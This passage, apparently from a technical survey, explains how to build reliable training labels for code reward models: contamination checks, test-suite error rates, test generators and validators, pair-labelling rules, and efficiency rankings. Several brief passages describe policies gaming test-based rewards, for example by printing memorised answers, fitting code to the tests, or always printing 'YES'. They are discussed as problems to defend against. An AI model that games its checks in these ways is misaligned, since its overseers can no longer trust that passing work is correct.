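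Contamination also inflates test results. Li, Choi and colleagues guarded against it by training only on data from no later than 14 July 2021 and testing on problems from after 21 September that year. This protected their own system, but a language model pre-trained since then may have seen the test problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports a stronger safeguard, an evaluation on the IOI 2026 problems before their public release.

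Developers can also search for text shared between the training and evaluation problems. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that none of its 1,055 evaluation problems shared five or more 60-character sequences with any training problem. Such a check can miss reworded problems, and it covers only the data the developer added, not the model's pre-training data.

Training data checked for overlap with one benchmark may still overlap with others. Luo and colleagues checked DeepCoder against later LiveCodeBench problems and 57 Codeforces contests. But DeepCoder contains TACO problems, and about 46% of TACO overlaps with CodeContests. The training data may therefore have included some of the 239 CodeContests problems on which Zhu and colleagues tested their policies.

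Near-duplicate programs cause a similar difficulty, because if copies of one program are in both the training and test data, the reward model can do well on the test by remembering it. Keeping all programs for a problem in the same set avoids this, as long as the developer first merges copies of the same problem that appear under different names. Near-duplicates can also be removed. Li, Fu and colleagues collected 2,045,502 programs for TACO and kept 1,539,152 after removing near-duplicates, which they identified using a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.85. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements two programs share divided by the number found in either.

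A developer should remove near-duplicate programs that have the same verdict but keep those with opposite verdicts. Changing one "<" to "<=" can turn a wrong program into a correct one, and the two versions make an excellent pair to compare.

### Problems that every attempt solves or fails

A problem supplies no correctness pair if all the sampled programs pass or all of them fail. If each program has an independent chance *p* of passing, the chance that *n* programs include both a success and a failure is:

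1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the policy writes eight programs for a problem, the chance that at least one passes and at least one fails is 99% when it solves the problem half the time, 34% when it solves it 95% of the time, and 8% when it solves it 99% of the time. The chances are also 34% and 8% when it fails 95% and 99% of the time. Zeng and colleagues found a pair that met their rules, which included a minimum gap in pass ratio, for only 46,618 problems in AceCode-87K.

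The right difficulty depends on who writes the programs. As a policy improves, it stops failing the old contest problems, and developers need harder problems or programs from weaker models. Failed human submissions from contest archives can fill some of the gap, but developers should then also include correct programs written by people, so that the reward model can't use authorship to predict correctness.

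### Permission to use the data

A developer may not have the right to copy a problem even if it is publicly available. Hendrycks and colleagues collected only publicly visible pages for APPS. The Kattis problems carried a licence that allows reuse, but some of the other material may be under copyright, and for this they relied on the American doctrine of fair use. Their argument depended partly on APPS being non-commercial, so a company training a commercial reward model could not simply adopt the same argument. Developers can also ask for permission, as *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) did with a course instructor in Singapore before redistributing problems from the course's contests.

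The programs also belong to the people who wrote them. Hendrycks and colleagues did not notify the programmers whose solutions they collected, though they removed identifying comments. CodeNet replaces user names with anonymous numbers. A programmer's style can still identify them after either step.

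## Checking that the tests label programs correctly

Developers label each program by running it on the problem's tests. The reward model learns from these labels as if they were correct, so mistakes in the tests become mistakes in the training data. Most contest datasets can't rely on the organisers' own tests. LeetCode and Codeforces do not publish their hidden tests (*VeriContest*, 2026), so dataset developers have to write substitutes.

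Test suites mislabel wrong programs that pass every test (false positives) and correct programs that fail at least one (false negatives).

### How wrong programs pass

In the pair-counting problem, program B miscounts some lists with repeated numbers and program C is too slow for long lists. Both programs pass a suite of 50 short lists without repeated numbers, and they also pass a suite of 500 such lists. More tests help only if they can expose errors that the old ones miss, which here requires lists that are long or contain repeated numbers.

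Tests with large inputs can also fail to catch slow programs. *HARDTESTGEN* gives the example of a problem that asks for the sum of the distances from every node in a tree to its root, where a tree is a network that branches out from a single root. A naive program walks the whole path for each node. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, a typical path has about a dozen steps, so the naive program needs roughly a million steps. If the tree is a single long chain, the same program needs about 5 billion steps and runs out of time. A random generator will almost never produce that chain, so someone has to think of adding it to the tests.

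If a problem has few possible answers, an incorrect program can pass its tests without solving it. For example, if the answer to every test is "YES", a program that always prints "YES" passes.

Developers sometimes judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. KodCode's pipeline requires 100% branch coverage, but Zhu and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the tests are complete. Program B has only one condition, and the list 2, 4 with the target 6 makes it false once and true once, so that single test covers every branch, and B passes it.

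### How correct programs fail

Some problems have several valid answers. Suppose the problem asked for any one pair with the right sum instead of the number of pairs. For the list 1, 5, 2, 4 and the target 6, both "1 5" and "2 4" are correct, but a test that compares the output with a single stored answer rejects one of them. Storing every valid answer is rarely practical, since even ten independent tasks can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Contest organisers instead write a *checker*, a program that reads the input and the output and checks whether the answer is valid. In HardTests, 25.4% of problems need one.

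Tests with invalid inputs can also cause correct programs to be labeled incorrect. A contest problem specifies constraints on its input, for example that no task has to wait for itself, and a correct program may crash or run forever if a test violates them. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests and found that only 67.1% had valid inputs.

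The expected output can also be wrong, especially if a language model wrote it. The sandbox, the isolated environment where the developer runs the programs, may also be slower than the contest's server. A program that takes 1.5 seconds on the contest site may take 3 seconds on a busy machine and exceed a two-second limit. Raising the limit allows that program to pass, but also allows some programs that are too slow for the contest to pass.

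### What small error rates do to the labels

Suppose a policy writes 100 programs for a problem and 20 of them are correct. The tests accept all 20 and reject 90% of the 80 wrong ones. Eight wrong programs pass, so only 20 of the 28 passing programs (71%) are correct. If the tests reject 99% of the wrong programs, the figure rises to 96%.

On a harder problem, only 2 of the 100 programs might be correct. Tests that reject 90% of the other 98 let through about ten, so only 17% of the passing programs are correct. In general, if a share *c* of the programs is correct, and a share *w* of the wrong ones passes, the share of passing programs that are correct is:

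c / (c + (1 − c) × w)

| Correct programs out of 100 | Passing programs that are correct, at 90% rejection | At 99% rejection | Rejection needed for 95% to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 99% | 94.7% |
| 20 | 71% | 96% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 17% | 67% | 99.9% |

False negatives do the most harm on easy problems. If 98 of 100 programs are correct and the tests wrongly reject a tenth of the correct ones, about ten correct programs fail along with the two wrong ones, so most of the rejected programs are correct.

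Test errors also affect preference pairs. If the tests for the problem with 20 correct programs fail 10% of correct programs and pass 10% of wrong ones, then 18 correct and 8 wrong programs pass, while 2 correct and 72 wrong programs fail. Pairing every passing program with every failing one gives 26 × 74 = 1,924 pairs. In 1,296 of them, or 67%, the preferred program is correct and the rejected one is wrong, as intended. Another 576 pairs, or 30%, contain two wrong programs, and 36 contain two correct ones. The label is backwards in 16 pairs, less than 1%.

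Most of the damage therefore comes from pairs in which both programs are wrong, which teach the reward model to prefer the faults that the tests miss. These faults usually follow a pattern, so their effects cancel out less over many pairs than those of random faults would. For example, when the tests contain only small inputs, they repeatedly label slow programs as better, and the reward model learns that speed doesn't matter.

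### AlphaCode's mutated tests

Li, Choi and colleagues measured the problem in 2022, when they built CodeContests for AlphaCode. For each of 50 problems, they read one program that their model had written and that had passed the tests. They did the same for APPS and for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
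|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | Not measured |
| CodeContests before extra tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests with extra tests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The third column, which they called a false positive rate, is the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. Many later papers use the term for the share of *wrong* programs that pass. In the problem with 20 correct programs, where the tests reject 90% of wrong ones, the first figure is 29% and the second is 10%.

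The researchers produced the extra tests by mutating existing inputs, for instance adding one to a number or swapping characters in a string. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They repeated this for each problem until it had 200 new tests or had used ten hours of processor time.

The fall from 62% to 4% is large, but the 4% is only two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The figure also comes from CodeContests' validation problems, where the researchers had kept only problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different expected outputs among those tests. They did not apply this filter to the training problems, which also have fewer than half as many tests on average. A developer who trains a reward model on the training problems should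 expect a false positive rate higher than 4%.

Mutation was much less effective at catching slow programs, which made up another 42% of those that passed, because changing a few characters of a small input leaves it small. Mutation also doesn't check new inputs against a problem's stated input constraints, which explains many of the invalid inputs that Wang and colleagues later found.

### Programs that generate and check inputs

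CodeContests+ replaced the mutated tests. For each problem, a language model lists the constraints on the input and the mistakes that contestants might make, then writes a *generator*, a program that produces inputs of a requested size and type. The model also writes about 20 commands that run the generator to produce cases ranging from small to the largest allowed. The generator can produce inputs that are too large for a model to write out directly, such as a graph with a million nodes. A known correct solution is then run on the inputs to get the expected outputs.

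A second model writes a *validator*, a program that checks whether an input meets the problem's constraints. If the validator finds a violation, it reports the details, and the first model revises the generator. The pipeline tests the validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement. This catches a validator that is too strict, but not one that omits a constraint. Human organisers also miss invalid tests, as happened with one problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals. A third model writes checkers for problems with several valid answers.

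Wang and colleagues tested the result on 1.72 million human submissions that the contest sites had already judged. They took up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs for each of 10,166 problems and ran them on the old and new tests, which required more than 300 million runs. For each problem they calculated an acceptance rate (the share of correct programs that pass) and a rejection rate (the share of incorrect programs that fail). The research papers call these the true positive rate and true negative rate.

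On over 4,000 problems, the original tests accepted at most 10% of the correct programs. They also rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs on these problems, but only because they rejected nearly everything. The largest version of the new tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones on nearly twice as many problems as the original tests did. Even the smallest version, with a quarter as many tests as the original, did so on over 80% more problems than the original.

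*HARDTESTGEN* uses a similar method but does more to catch particular mistakes. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, then writes generators for random inputs. For problems with only a few possible answers, it writes a separate generator for each answer. It also describes several flawed solutions, such as one that tries every possibility, and writes generators for inputs that would make them fail. To obtain the expected outputs, the pipeline runs up to eight human solutions and looks for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The model calls cost an average of $0.23 per problem, and the pipeline produced tests for 26,600 problems.

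They checked these tests against official verdicts by running programs on AtCoder's published tests and submitting others to Codeforces. Precision, the share of programs passing the tests that were actually correct, depended heavily on who had written the programs. The next table shows precision for the hardest problems.

| Author of the programs | TACO's tests | CodeContests' tests | HardTests |
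|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17.8% | 10.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 34.1% | 24.1% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 57.7% | 82.4% |
| Human contestants | 62.2% | 56.8% | 64.2% |

The three language models worked on the same problems, so the differences between them come from their programs. The arithmetic above predicts this pattern, because a weaker model writes fewer correct programs, so wrong ones make up a larger share of those that pass. The kind of mistake also matters, and 30.0% of the language models' wrong programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the humans'. A test suite that works well on archived human submissions can therefore give much worse labels for a small policy's programs.

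HardTests also has a smaller advantage on programs written by humans. Averaged over all difficulty levels, 79.1% of the human-written programs that passed HardTests were correct, slightly below the 81.5% for TACO's tests. But HardTests accepted 93.0% of the correct human-written programs, while TACO's tests accepted only 80.8%.

When the test suite contained only the small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, its average precision on the 7B model's programs was 42.4%. Adding the random or answer-by-answer generators raised precision to 64.7%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 79.2%. The share of correct programs accepted fell by less than one percentage point.

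### Tests built from programs that fail

Newer methods run real programs while they design the tests. In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a test generator, then ran the resulting tests on programs known to be correct or incorrect. They showed GPT-5 which incorrect programs had passed and which correct ones had failed, and it revised the generator. They repeated this for up to three rounds, stopping early if the tests accepted 95% of the correct programs and rejected 90% of the incorrect ones.

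The researchers compared four collections of tests on about 11 million programs. They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each collection as the reward. Before this training, the policy solved 25.1% of LiveCodeBench problems.

| Tests | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | LiveCodeBench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 27.1% |
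| CodeContests+ (largest version) | 83.8% | 89.4% | 29.6% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% | 26.5% |
| CodeContests-O | 89.4% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

CodeContests-O has about 40 tests per problem, fewer than half as many as the largest version of CodeContests+. Its two rates may be somewhat too high, because the programs used to measure them came from the same pool as those used to revise the tests. The LiveCodeBench score doesn't have this problem. HardTests rejected about as many wrong programs as CodeContests+ but passed far fewer correct ones, and the policy trained with it improved less. This suggests that false negatives can hurt training too.

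In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured a very different acceptance rate for HardTests: 98.3% on problems with one valid answer and 86.6% on those with several. They had first removed invalid inputs, written their own checkers and reproduced the Codeforces compiler setup. They also used different problems and only C++ programs. Still, the difference between the studies suggests that an acceptance rate depends on the validator, the checker and the sandbox as much as on the tests.

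CodeHacker writes tests against individual programs. It imitates a practice on Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" a rival's accepted program by finding an input that breaks it. A language model reads a wrong program that the existing tests accept, runs small experiments on it and writes code to generate an input that should make it fail. A hack counts only if the validator accepts the input and the official solution handles it correctly. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded against 64.8% of its targets with extended reasoning and 23.8% without it.

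On problems with one valid answer, adding the hacks to CodeContests+ raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 85.7% to 96.3%, while the share of correct programs accepted stayed at about 96%. If 20 of 100 programs are correct, correct programs would rise from 63% to 87% of those that pass. The gain may be smaller for a new policy, since the model designed the hacks around wrong programs from this collection.

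Shi and colleagues also found that invalid inputs can make tests seem better at catching wrong programs than they are. On problems with several valid answers, removing the invalid inputs lowered the rejection rate from 82.18% to 82.08%, because some wrong programs had failed only on those inputs.

Other recent projects follow the same approach. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) revise tests over several rounds based on how candidate programs behave on them, and remove redundant tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that many CodeContests+ tests are too similar to one another, and builds new ones from faulty programs.

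### Tests without a trusted solution

All the methods above take their expected outputs from a known correct program. AceCode-87K has no such programs, so Zeng and colleagues filtered its tests with programs written by a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The filter reduced the average number of tests per question from 18.3 to 15.9 and removed 30% of the questions.

To measure the filter's effect, they trained one reward model on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data, and used each to choose the best of 16 programs. Filtering raised the average benchmark score from 45.2 to 47.7 for programs by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 56.6 to 57.6 for those by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. For the Qwen programs, the score rose from 36.9 to 40.1 on LiveCodeBench, the benchmark closest to contests, but fell from 86.0 to 82.9 on a version of HumanEval with extra tests.

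The filter is circular because it checks the tests against a program that may itself be wrong. Suppose the stronger model solved the pair-counting problem with program B. For the list 3, 3, 3 and the target 6, the filter would remove a test that expects the right answer, 3, and keep one that expects 2. Program A would then fail and B would pass, so the label would be backwards. Filtering makes the tests agree with one another, and agreement often indicates that tests are correct but doesn't prove it. Here the checking model and the reward model also came from the same family, so they may misread a question in the same way.

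The majority vote in rStar-Coder's pipeline does not fully remove this circularity. Zhu and colleagues observe that difficult tests often fail to get a majority. The pipeline therefore tends to discard tests that would expose subtle mistakes.

In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether using more model-written tests could make up for the tests' poor quality. They trained CodeRM-8B, a small model that, despite its name, writes tests rather than scoring programs itself. Their method runs every candidate program on up to 100 generated tests and chooses the program that passes the most.

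Using more tests led to better choices of programs, especially on hard problems. A single CodeRM-8B test labeled 69.6% of programs correctly, and 100 tests together labeled 80.5% correctly. The improvement came entirely from false negatives, which fell from 38.6% to 22.7% of correct programs, while false positives rose from 11.2% to 16.5% of wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, choosing programs with these tests raised Llama3-8B's score only from 12.0% to 15.2%.

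The finding depends on combining test results by vote. A strict pass label requires a program to pass every test, so one wrong expected output rejects every correct program. If each test independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a suite of 16 tests has a 72% chance of being error-free, but a suite of 100 has only a 13% chance. Labels based on the fraction of tests passed reduce this problem but have other drawbacks. With strict labels, a developer should add model-written tests only if a trusted solution can supply the expected outputs.

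### Whether better tests give better reward models

Zhu and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model based on DeepCoder data and another with a reward model based on KodCode data. The DeepCoder policy scored 4.37 percentage points higher on Codeforces problems. Zhu and colleagues credit DeepCoder's verified data, but the two datasets also contain different problems.

The same difficulty affects their other comparison, which used the tests directly as the reward. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks after training on DeepCoder and 33.5% after training on KodCode.

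*HARDTESTGEN* trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same set of about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests as the reward and once with HardTests. The model's chance of solving a LiveCodeBench problem in one attempt was 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests, and 39.4% after training with HardTests. The share of problems solved within ten attempts was 57.1% with TACO's tests and 64.8% with HardTests. The evaluation had only 105 problems, so the 2.4-point difference on single attempts could easily be chance.

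That experiment trained a policy directly on test results. Zeng and colleagues' filter experiment is the closest equivalent for reward models, although the filter also removed questions. Together, the results make it likely that better tests give better reward models, but they don't show how much of the 4.37-point gap on Codeforces comes from the tests.

### Auditing a new dataset

A developer can check a new dataset before using it to label any pairs:

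1. Remove problems that the tests cannot judge, such as those that need an image or have no known correct program. This kind of cleaning took CodeContests+ from 13,610 problems to 11,690.

2. Run several trusted correct programs on every test, in the same sandbox that will label the data. If they all fail a test, suspect an invalid input or a wrong expected output. If their outputs differ, the problem probably needs a checker. If a program passes on one run and exceeds the time limit on the next, the sandbox is too slow or too busy. *PaCoRe* describes a similar check, which judges all the programs supplied with its contest problems.

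3. Test the validator and the checker too. Give the validator some unusual legal inputs and some illegal ones. Give the checker a valid answer that differs from the stored one, and a wrong answer in the right format.

4. Run wrong programs, including archived submissions, slow solutions and the policy's own failures. If there are too few, make more by introducing errors into correct programs, as *VeriContest* does. Set some wrong programs aside and use them only to measure the rejection rate, never to design tests.

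5. Calculate the acceptance and rejection rates for each problem. Wang and colleagues required at least 90% for both, but that is too lenient for problems that the policy rarely solves. If only 2% of its programs are correct, the tests must reject 99.9% of the wrong ones for 95% of the passing programs to be correct. Confirming such a rate would take thousands of wrong programs, so it is usually easier to drop the problem or check each passing program individually.

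6. Read a random sample of the policy's passing programs, with extra weight on hard problems. If none of 50 is wrong, the true rate could still be about 6%. With 300, the limit falls to about 1%. Official verdicts would be more reliable than reading, but Shi and colleagues warn against sending automated tests to public contest sites, because this slows the service for contestants.

7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 whenever a different policy writes the programs, since it will solve a different share of the problems and make different mistakes.

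## Turning test results into pairs and rankings

After a developer runs every program for a problem, each program has a pass ratio. The Bradley-Terry loss is computed on pairs, so the developer must decide which programs to compare and which one in each pair to label as better. Different rules for making these choices can produce very different training data from the same test results.

### Three rules applied to six programs

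Suppose a policy writes six programs for one problem, with pass ratios of 1.0, 0.9, 0.85, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. If the tests are sound, only the first program is correct.

CodeScaler uses *strict pass labels*, which pair each program that passes every test with each program that fails at least one. This gives 5 pairs, and the correct program is the better one in each.

Zeng and colleagues used a looser rule for AceCoder. The better program must have a pass ratio above 0.8, the worse one must have a ratio above 0, and the gap must exceed 0.4. This gives 6 pairs, in which the programs with 1.0, 0.9 and 0.85 each beat the programs with 0.4 and 0.3. No pair contains both the correct program and one of the two that nearly pass.

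A *full ranking* pairs any two programs with different pass ratios, which gives 15 pairs. Only 5 of them include the correct program.

The effect on the reward model is easiest to see at the start of training. If the network gives all six programs the same score, each pair pushes the better program's score up by 0.5 and the worse program's score down by 0.5. The total push on each program is then:

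| Pass ratio | Strict pass labels | AceCoder's rule | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +2.5 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| 0.85 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | Not used | −2.5 |

Strict labels train the network to separate the correct program from the other five, without ranking those five. AceCoder's rule raises the scores of two faulty programs as much as that of the correct one, so the network learns to recognise programs that mostly work. With a full ranking, it learns that every additional test passed makes a program better.

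Strict labels suit best-of-N sampling well. If the six candidates include a correct program, the reward model only has to rank it first. If none is correct, the chosen program will fail whatever the order. The order of failing programs matters more in reinforcement learning, because the policy also learns from differences in their scores.

### Near misses and zero scores

Zeng and colleagues required a large gap because a small difference in pass ratio may not mean that one program is more accurate than another. The rule also tolerates some errors in their model-written tests. With 16 tests, about the average in AceCode-87K, the better program in a pair can fail up to three but must pass at least seven more than the worse one. A single wrong expected output lowers a correct program's pass ratio to 0.94, which is still high enough for the better program.

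Because of this tolerance, and because no pass ratio exceeds 1.0, the worse program in a pair always has a ratio below 0.6. A program above 0.8 therefore appears only as the better one, and a program between 0.6 and 0.8 never appears. The reward model is never trained on a pair in which one subtle bug makes a program worse, although that is often the only difference between a strong policy's good and bad attempts. This may partly explain why the AceCoder models did little better than guessing on CodeJudgeBench.

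Paul and colleagues tested dozens of other reward models on a set of programs that pass most but not all of their tests, and found that most of the models also could not tell degrees of partial correctness apart. The set has only 37 pairs, too few to distinguish models with similar accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues dropped programs with a pass ratio of 0 because many had failed for minor reasons, such as a small syntax error or a Python package missing from the test environment. If such a program used a sound method, pairing it with the 0.85 program would teach the reward model to prefer a faulty method to a sound one.

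The case for dropping programs that score zero is weaker under strict labels, because a program with a syntax error is worse than one that passes every test, even if the error is easy to fix. But a program that fails because the developer's environment lacks a package may be correct, so installing the package and rerunning the program is better than guessing.

Another option is to separate the kinds of failure. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward for Python programs that rises in stages:

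- 0 if the program has a syntax error
- 0.2 if it parses
- 0.4 if it also runs without crashing
- 0.6 if it also prints something
- up to 1.0 in proportion to the tests it passes

The same scale could rank failing programs for a reward model, but it would produce some bad labels. A one-line program that prints 0 for every input scores at least 0.6, while a nearly finished solution that crashes because of a missing package scores 0.2.

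### Strict labels against a 0.7 threshold

Zhu and colleagues tested whether near misses should count as good programs. They trained one version of CodeScaler with strict labels and another with labels that counted every program with a pass ratio above 0.7 as good. In the six-program example, the looser labels would count two wrong programs as good along with the correct one. They then used each version as the reward for training Qwen3-8B-Base and, separately, to choose the best of eight programs.

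| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning, strict | Reinforcement learning, 0.7 threshold | Best-of-8, strict | Best-of-8, 0.7 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 24.80 | 24.20 | 41.29 | 40.84 |
| CodeContests | 33.94 | 35.04 | 36.82 | 35.88 |
| MBPP | 75.90 | 71.09 | 80.09 | 79.64 |
| Codeforces | 19.61 | 21.44 | 13.33 | 13.28 |
| Average | 38.56 | 37.94 | 42.88 | 42.41 |

Strict labels had the higher average in both reinforcement learning and best-of-8. In reinforcement learning, the threshold version scored higher on CodeContests and Codeforces but almost five points lower on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Without MBPP, the threshold version would have the higher average, 26.89 to 26.12. In best-of-8, strict labels scored higher on all four benchmarks, by less than one point each.

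Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower averages to less reliable labels, since a program with a high pass ratio can still contain logical errors. That explains the MBPP result but not the gains on the two contest benchmarks. Perhaps the lower threshold helps on hard problems, where fully correct programs are rare and strict labels produce few pairs. The experiment doesn't test this, and differences of one or two points between training runs could be chance. The largest difference in the table is on MBPP, so strict labels seem safer for a reward model that must also handle simple exercises.

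The comparison used DeepCoder's verified tests, so it doesn't show that strict labels would have worked better with the less reliable tests in AceCode-87K.

### Why passing more tests need not mean being closer to correct

A pass ratio counts every test equally, even if several check for the same mistake. In the pair-counting problem, program B passes 15 of the original 20 tests and program C passes 12. Suppose the developer adds ten short lists with repeated numbers, all of which B miscounts and C gets right. B's pass ratio falls to 0.50 and C's rises to 0.73, so their order reverses although neither program has changed. Under strict labels, both programs are wrong before and after the addition, so they never form a pair.

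A trivial program can also have a high pass ratio. If the answer to 17 of a problem's 20 tests is "YES", a program that always prints "YES" has a pass ratio of 0.85. AceCoder's rule would label it better than a serious attempt that passes eight tests. DeepCoder's reinforcement learning rewards only programs that pass every test. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this is meant to stop a policy from earning rewards by printing memorised answers or handling only simple cases.

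Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious case in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. The problem gives a grid of numbers and asks, for each cell, for the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12345. One program multiplies the whole grid into one number and then divides by each cell in turn. It passes 84% of the tests before the numbers become so large that it runs out of time. Another program uses a more promising method but passes fewer tests because of a logical error. Fixing that error could make the second program correct, whereas the first needs a new method even though it passes more tests.

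To see how common this is, the researchers took 392 problems for which none of a policy's 16 programs passed every test. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger language model, compare each program with a passing solution and classify it as needing only a small repair or having a deeper fault, such as a different method, code fitted to the tests or an algorithm that was too slow.

For 318 of the problems, there were both repairable programs and programs with a deeper fault. In 116 of these, or 36.5%, the best program with a deeper fault passed a larger share of the tests than the best repairable one. A full ranking would put the program that is further from working first in those pairs. The classification depends on DeepSeek-R1's judgement and on a single reference solution, so it may count a sound but unfamiliar method as a deeper fault. Even so, the pass ratio misorders the best attempts too often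 to be a good measure of progress.

Giving harder tests more weight did not improve results when Li, Liu and colleagues used pass ratios directly as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy solved 40.4% of test problems in one attempt, compared with 40.6% when the reward required a full pass. A shortage of intermediate scores does not explain this, because in groups where the programs had different pass ratios, 47.2% of the programs had ratios between 0 and 1.

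A developer who has the result of every test could use a more cautious rule for failing programs, and label one better than another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Programs B and C would then form no pair, because each passes some tests that the other fails. Duplicating a test would no longer change any label. The rule only partly solves the problem, because it would still rank the enormous-number program above a nearly correct one that fails every test.

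### Ranking correct programs by running time and memory

Two correct programs have the same pass ratio, but they can still be ranked by running time or memory use. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, built a dataset called PIE from the C++ programs in CodeNet. For each problem, they paired each of a contestant's accepted submissions with every later one, and kept the pairs in which the later program was more than 10% faster. In one example, the slower program adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, while the faster one calculates N(N + 1)/2.

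PIE's training set has 77,967 pairs from 1,474 problems. Some problems have far more pairs than others, so the researchers also made a smaller set of 4,085 pairs with large speed-ups and no more than four pairs per problem. *ECO* (2025) reports a severe imbalance in PIE's test set too, and uses a balanced selection of 255 slow programs instead.

The main difficulty is measuring time accurately. In CodeNet, two identical submissions to the same problem have recorded running times that differ by a factor of 2.44. Shypula and colleagues timed 500 programs against exact copies of themselves, using a tool made for precise benchmarking. The ratio of the two times should have been 1, but it averaged 1.12, and in the top 5% of pairs it was 1.91. A ratio of 1.12 corresponds to a reduction in running time of almost 11%, so an unchanged program could pass PIE's 10% threshold.

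The final dataset replaces CodeNet's times with times from gem5, software that simulates a processor in detail. A program that uses no randomness gets the same time in every simulation. The labels required more than 42.8 million simulations.

This approach works for compiled languages such as C++, but much code from language models is in Python. For *ECCO*, Waghjale, Veerendranath and Wang (2024) reran about 187,000 pairs of slow and fast Python programs from CodeNet on one fixed type of cloud machine. They removed duplicates, programs that failed their tests, and pairs in which the supposedly faster program was slower, which left about 51,500 pairs. They recorded memory use as well as time, and ranked new programs by the share of contestants' programs that were slower or used more memory.

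A ranking of this kind can put one program above another because of a difference smaller than the measurement error. Developers can avoid the least reliable labels by pairing only programs whose results differ by a wide margin. Small test inputs also hide differences in speed. *Learning to Improve Code Efficiency* (2022) used only correct submissions to Google's Code Jam contest and compared their running times on the largest test.

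Some measured improvements have little to do with better algorithms. Shypula and colleagues examined 120 edits by a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on PIE and similar synthetic examples. About a quarter of the changes sped up how the program read its input or printed its output, for instance by replacing one standard C++ function with another. In 10 cases, the program was faster because it reserved less space for its data, which suggests that the tests lacked inputs large enough to need the space. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favour certain input functions or arrays too small for large inputs.

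Time and memory can also give opposite labels. In the pair-counting problem, program A can save time by not sorting the list, while program D can use less extra memory by sorting it in place. If training data ranks some pairs by time and others by memory, the reward model needs to be given the measure for each pair. Paul and colleagues included both kinds of pair from contest data when training their Themis models. For most training examples, an instruction specified the single quality to judge. This matters because most existing reward models judge efficiency far less accurately than correctness.

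### Partial credit, optimisation contests and standings

Olympiad points rank failing programs more carefully than a pass ratio does. In *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, Forišek discusses how well automatic tests meet olympiad organisers' goals. Two of the goals Forišek lists are that a correct and reasonably efficient algorithm should score more than an incorrect one, and that the points for a correct algorithm should depend on how quickly its running time grows with input size. The pair-counting example fits these goals, since the slow program C outscored program B under olympiad rules.

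The points still depend on the tests, and Forišek notes that test inputs often fail to expose every flawed submission. The ISC, a contest scientific committee, also warns in its procedures that a program whose behaviour varies between runs may gain or lose points each time the judges rerun it. A developer should run such a program several times before using its score as a label.

A program can also score higher than another without solving everything the other solves. One program might earn 40 points on small inputs, while another earns 50 on a special kind of large input and none on the small ones. Comparing them subtask by subtask avoids treating the second as a simple improvement on the first.

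In optimisation contests, a graded score directly measures what the program is meant to optimise. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, in which nobody knows the best possible answer. In one of them, a program receives 1,000 food orders, chooses 50 and plans a delivery route. A route of length T scores 100,000,000 / (1,000 + T), rounded to a whole number, so a length of 5,000 earns 16,667 points and a length of 4,000 earns 20,000. Each program runs on 100 test cases, and an invalid result on any of them reduces its total to zero.

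Two valid programs for this problem can form a meaningful pair even if neither is perfect. But some contests in the collection use relative scores, which depend on the other entrants. A program's score may be its result divided by the best entrant's result on each test, or points based on its rank.

When each program's score is divided by the best result on that test, a new entrant can reverse the order of two existing programs. Suppose program X scores 100 and 50 on two tests, and program Y scores 60 and 80. If they are the only entrants, X's relative scores total 1.625 and Y's total 1.6. If a third program then scores 200 on the first test and 0 on the second, X's total falls to 1.125 and Y's to 1.3, which puts Y ahead. A developer can avoid this by comparing the raw results of X and Y directly, and by making no pair when each wins on a different test.

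ALE-Bench includes the software that scores programs, so a developer can sample new programs from a policy and rank them. Its main limitation is the small number of problems. The programs also use all their allotted time to search for better answers, so faster hardware can raise their scores. Imajuku and colleagues therefore specify the processor that must run them.

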